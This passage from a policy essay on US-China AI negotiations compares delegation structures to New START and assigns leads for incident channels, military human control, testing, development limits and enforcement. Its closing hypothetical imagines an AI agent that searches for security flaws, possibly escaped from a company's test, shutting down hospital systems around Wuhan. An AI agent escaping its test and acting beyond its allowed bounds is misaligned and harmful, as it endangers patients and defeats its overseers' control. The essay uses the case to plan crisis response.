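Researchers from both countries already meet in unofficial dialogues, and Kimmel cites a count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West. These can help prepare for negotiations, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues that nothing replaces direct talks between governments.

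### How New START divided the work

The teams that negotiated New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, offer a model for a delegation that needs several kinds of expertise. Diplomats led both teams. Rose Gottemoeller, an assistant secretary of state, led the American team, and Anatoly Antonov, who ran the Russian foreign ministry's department for security and disarmament, led the Russian one. Military officers, defence officials and weapons experts served under them, mostly in working groups in Geneva.

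The working groups dealt with definitions, notifications, inspections and how to destroy or convert a launcher. For example, they had to find a way for an inspector to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built. Under the treaty, the host covers the warheads before opening the front of the missile, and the inspector counts the shapes. Someone who had never seen the inside of a missile would have had trouble judging whether that was safe.

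Some disputes were too sensitive for the working groups. One was over the data that missiles transmit during test flights. The United States wanted to keep exchanging these data, but Russia was testing new missiles and the United States wasn't, so Russia would have given away more. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had a direct channel to General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. In January 2010 Mullen flew to Moscow with Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, and the visit helped to settle this and other disputes over verification. The treaty provides for each side to share data on up to five test launches a year.

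Obama and Dmitry Medvedev decided how deep the cuts should be. In July 2009 they announced a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads and a range of 500 to 1,100 missiles and bombers. The second range was so wide that it mostly showed how far apart they were. The treaty set the limits at 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. The presidents also had to deal with missile defence, because Medvedev pressed for restrictions late in the talks and Obama refused. In the preamble, the two countries acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are related, and Russia said separately that it might withdraw if American defences grew too much.

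A dispute could therefore go up to someone who could settle it, and the heads of delegation could then work the answer into the text. But the negotiators also had an older treaty to borrow from and decades of practice, and the two governments owned every missile, whereas nobody in the American government has that kind of control over OpenAI's models.

### Five subjects

It helps to ask the same three questions about any subject in the AI talks: who has the information, who would have to comply, and who can commit the state? The last column of the table is a judgement based on the answers.

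| Subject | Who has the information | Who must comply | Who can commit the state | Best lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | AI companies and the victims | Duty officers, and companies that report to them | A minister with the leader's approval | A civilian centre with technical staff and a military deputy |
| Human control of military decisions | Armed forces | Commanders | The two presidents | Defence officials, with diplomats and lawyers drafting |
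| Testing before release | AI companies and government testers | AI companies | Unclear while testing is voluntary | Technical evaluators |
| Limits on development | AI companies, chip suppliers and intelligence agencies | AI companies and economic ministries | The presidents, probably with Congress | A senior political figure with a mixed delegation |
| Enforcement | Intelligence agencies and export control officials | Both governments | The two presidents | The presidents and their closest security advisers |

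Elmgren and Koh want civilians to run the incident channel because Beijing tends to cut military contacts when it is angry. They add that the existing defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice before a call. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect a call from the American defence secretary. But a civilian channel might not be much more reliable. Elmgren and Koh note that the hotline between the two capitals, which is separate from the military one, went unanswered after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001. Using a channel regularly may matter more than whether civilians or the military run it.

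They suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Their model, the American nuclear centre, has a State Department official as director and a senior serving military officer as deputy. They propose a deputy from CAISI for an AI centre, but the centre probably needs a military officer as well, because some incidents will look like attacks. Bessent and He could still negotiate the terms and then hand over the daily work.

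Defence officials have the strongest claim to lead talks on human control of military decisions, because neither the US Treasury nor China's foreign ministry can give orders to its country's armed forces. A proposal published in Breaking Defense (2025) was for Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify human control of nuclear weapons. Officers could do the same for other weapons, for instance by listing the decisions that a machine may never take alone.

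Verification would be difficult because outside observers of a strike can't tell whether a person approved it. The officers could at least describe when in the process a person approves a strike and agree to compare records after an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody defines the limits. An army that values speed has reason to seek wide exceptions, so the presidents would have to decide which to accept.

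Technical evaluators can lead the talks on testing before release, as long as the governments exchange only methods. Singer would have them compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, but would exclude some information, such as the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He reports that Shanghai AI Lab has tested for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his own company's.

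China would still have to choose a counterpart for CAISI. Its national AI safety body is a network of institutions that doesn't test models itself, and one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. If the governments later wanted to hold back a model that failed a test, the evaluators would need a minister or a president to act on their findings.

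Some of these writers don't think governments should negotiate limits on development. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange in which neither side trades concessions. R Street argues that a research programme that complies with a treaty would look the same as one that breaks it, and that AI has nothing to measure that is comparable to a warship's tonnage. Counting chips would be a partial substitute, at least while frontier training needs so many of them.

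If the governments wanted limits, the New START model would fit best. The State Department's arms control bureau knows how to write verification rules, although Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work with so much commercial money at stake. The head of delegation would need enough standing to bargain with the Commerce Department and the companies as well as with China. Bessent might have that standing, but in September he said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, so he would need new instructions from Trump.

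The presidents have to stay closely involved in enforcement, because it means deciding whether to punish a rival power. Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence of a breach, but showing it to the other side could reveal how they got it, and a head of delegation can't take that risk alone. Defence officials could advise on whether a threat was realistic, and economic officials on which trade measures would hurt the violator most. American officials say export controls aren't up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep them out of the AI talks. Keeping them out may help the testing exchange, but it removes the most practical penalty short of force.

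The people who run the incident channel should probably have no part in enforcement. A duty officer who thinks her report will become evidence for sanctions has a reason to report late or leave things out.

### Eleven hospitals at three in the morning

Suppose computers fail at eleven hospitals around Wuhan. The hospitals turn ambulances away, and a patient dies on the way to another city. Chinese investigators trace the activity to a data centre in Virginia, where an American company is testing an AI agent that searches for security flaws. Neither government knows whether the agent escaped from the test, a criminal stole it, or American military hackers are using it.

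VOA reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the incident channel to cover roughly this sort of case. But in mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Under the arrangement in the table, a technician at China's internet regulator calls the American centre. She gives the addresses of the affected machines and says what the intruder did to them and when. The American on duty calls the company, whose engineers find the agent and shut it down. Only they can do this quickly, but the company's lawyers may want them to say nothing. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Such rules would matter most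 here.

The Americans then send China a list of every system the agent entered and every password it took. An attacker would be reluctant to share such a list, because the hospitals could use it to lock the attacker out. The list is therefore better evidence of good faith than a State Department denial, though it isn't proof, since an attacker who had already finished might also share it.

Meanwhile the centre's military deputy asks US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, whether the agent was part of one. No engineer or diplomat at the centre could find that out as quickly. He also has to ask what American forces are doing, because the Chinese army may have noticed the same intrusion and begun to prepare a response. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that retaliation can make such a crisis worse, and that using AI-enabled weapons in the response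 creates another opportunity for AI to fail. The two defence establishments therefore need to be able to tell each other immediately that they aren't moving forces, which they can't do on a line that needs two days' notice.

Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments over who was responsible off the incident channel and use other channels for clear attacks by a government. That makes sense when the cause is known. In Wuhan, though, an American who had to establish that the incident was an accident before answering would lose the hours when the channel could help most. The two governments could agree that either may use it until the cause is known.

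If the company stops the agent within an hour, officials may be able to handle the rest. If hospitals keep failing or the Chinese army goes on alert, Trump and Xi have to speak to each other, because only they can order their forces to hold back. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The governments would have to decide beforehand whether eleven hospitals count as similarly critical.

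Bessent and He would be useful at that stage because each could get a message to his president, but they would be less useful in the first hour because neither can shut down an AI agent or speak for his country's military. The duty staff would work better if they already knew one another, which is one reason Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges between emergencies. A drill in the middle of the night would show whether somebody answers the call and whether the company lets its engineers talk.
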